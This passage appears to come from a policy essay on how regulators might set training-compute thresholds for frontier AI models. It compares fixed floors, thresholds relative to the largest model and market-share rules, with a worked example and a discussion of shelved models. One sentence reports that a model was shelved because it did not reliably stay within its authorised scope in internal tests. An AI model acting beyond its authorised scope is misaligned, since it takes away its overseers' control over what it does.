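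The French and German position shows why such a decision is political. Epoch estimates that the French company Mistral trained Mistral Large 2 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of Grok 4's compute would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above that.

California requires regular reviews but gives its agency less power. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested, advised that a law should include ways to update a threshold and to replace the metric if it stops working. Under SB 53, the state's technology department reviews the law's definitions every year and recommends changes, which the legislature then has to pass.

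Even a yearly update is slow when the largest run grows fivefold a year. If a regulator sets the threshold at 1/10 of the largest run and leaves it there, it will fall to about 1/15 of the largest run after three months, 1/22 after six and 1/50 after a year. A formula in the law would avoid a yearly argument over the threshold, and the regulator could publish the resulting number every quarter.

A threshold based on the largest model to date can only rise, unless the regulator corrects an earlier figure. Barring such a correction, a developer that plans a run below today's threshold can be sure it will still be below the threshold when it finishes. Developers would therefore have a fairly weak case for objecting that they can't plan around a moving number.

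The regulator's harder decision is how many models to catch. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, another study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think it is too hard to make a compute threshold track a fixed level of capability as algorithms improve. A factor of ten would meet their target in the median forecast, but not at either end of the interval. A regulator who wanted a particular number of models could simply rank them. Epoch AI, for example, labels a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest at its release, although the definition on its data downloads page is the five largest.

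### Five developers under four rules

Suppose A grows tenfold in a year and the other developers fivefold, so that the five have 400, 150, 75, 50 and 25 units. The table shows which developers each rule covers before and after.

| Rule | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 units | A, B | A, B, C, D, E |
| At least a tenth of the largest | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D |
| A share of at least 1,000 bp | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
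| At least 20 units or a share of at least 1,000 bp | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, E |

The fixed floor covers more developers as compute grows, while the two relative rules cover fewer because A has pulled ahead. The moving threshold stops covering E in the year its compute rises from 5 units to 25, and the share rule stops covering D when its compute rises from 10 to 50. If the same growth continued for three years, both relative rules would cover only A, even though B would have 3,750 units, more than ninety times what A had at the start.

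The last rule covers a developer that meets either test, much as American banks face the higher of two surcharges. At the start, the share test covers C and D, which are below the floor. After a year, every developer meets the floor, so the share test adds none. The share test would matter again only if the regulator raised the floor or had initially set it too high.

The combined rule keeps every developer above the floor on its list, so the list will grow much as Kumar and Manning's fixed counts do. They suggest that governments could either increase their staff and ease the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models altogether. The combined rule suits the first option. Every developer above the floor could be required to report its models and test them for dangerous capabilities, and those near the frontier could also face outside audits.

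The regulator could use the moving threshold instead of the share test for those heavier duties. I think this would be better because the regulator could apply it without every developer's figures, and a new entrant couldn't push anyone off the list.

### When one developer moves the line

A developer's share changes a little whenever anyone in the sample grows, whereas a threshold tied to the largest model changes only when somebody trains a larger one, and can then change a great deal. Before February 2025, the largest model in Epoch's data was Gemini Ultra, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. xAI then released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have raised the threshold ninefold. Epoch's list has numerical estimates for 25 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and 19 of them fall below the new threshold, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released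 only a week after Grok-3.

xAI's larger cluster did not make Claude 3.7 Sonnet any safer. With the three-month periods in Kumar and Manning's example, the model would still have been covered, because Gemini Ultra would still have set that quarter's threshold, but a similar model released in April would not have been.

Using the second-largest model as the reference would make the rule more stable. Before Grok-3 came out, that model was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Afterwards, Gemini Ultra would have been second, so the line would have risen by about a third instead of ninefold. Among the invented developers, the line after a year would be a tenth of B's 150 units, or 15, and E would be above it with 25.

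An error in the leader's compute figure moves the threshold in the same way. Epoch labels its estimate for Grok 4 "Speculative", which means it considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of 30 in either direction. A tenth of Grok 4's compute could therefore be anywhere from about 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers know the true figures for their own models, so the regulator should require the few companies that might have the largest model to report theirs.

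The regulator could also let developers keep their status after the line moves. If only individual models kept their status, E's old 5-unit model would stay covered, because it was within a factor of ten of the largest when E trained it, but oddly its new 25-unit model would not. Either keeping the developer on the list for several years or setting a floor would avoid this.

Better training methods make the gap below a moving threshold more serious. If the threshold rises fivefold a year and training efficiency triples each year, the best model just below the threshold improves each year as much as it would from 15 times the compute with the old methods. With a fixed threshold, the yearly improvement is equivalent to only 3 times the compute. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether risk comes from absolute compute or from distance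 to the frontier.

### Secret, shelved and paused models

The largest model may never be released. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. If a shelved model took more compute than any released one, the regulator has to decide whether that model should set the threshold for other developers.

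Suppose A has trained and shelved a 400-unit model, and its largest released model has 40 units. The other four developers have grown fivefold. If the shelved model counts, the threshold is 40 units, and E, with 25, falls below it because of a model that no customer can use. If only released models count, B's 150-unit model is the largest and the threshold is 15 units. The rule then covers E, but it covers A only because of A's older 40-unit model.

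A developer's duties should extend to every model it has trained, because criminals can steal a shelved model and an unreleased one can cause harm during testing. But the threshold for other developers should depend only on released models. If this sets the threshold too low, the regulator will cover a few developers unnecessarily, which is probably less harmful than setting it too high.

Leaving secret models out when setting the line also protects confidential information. If the regulator published a line of 40 units based on A's secret model, anyone could multiply it by ten and learn how much compute A had used. Rounding the published number would hide the exact figure, but people could still infer from a sudden tenfold rise that someone had trained a very large model.

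Public lists sometimes include models that are still being trained. Epoch's list of 33 models includes Llama 4 Behemoth, with a preliminary figure of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta was still training it when Epoch added it.

If the leading developers all stopped making larger models for a year, the line would stay still while smaller developers caught up, and the regulator would have more companies to supervise, whereas a jump leaves it with fewer. Kumar and Manning's figures for 2024 give some idea of the effect of a pause. Their largest model that year is GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than Gemini Ultra the year before, and their simulation has 31 models within a factor of ten of the largest, about twice as many as in any later year. Supervising more companies would be reasonable, since more of them would have models close to the most powerful in existence. But a developer just below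 the line could use the year to improve its methods, and might match the leaders without reaching a tenth of their compute.
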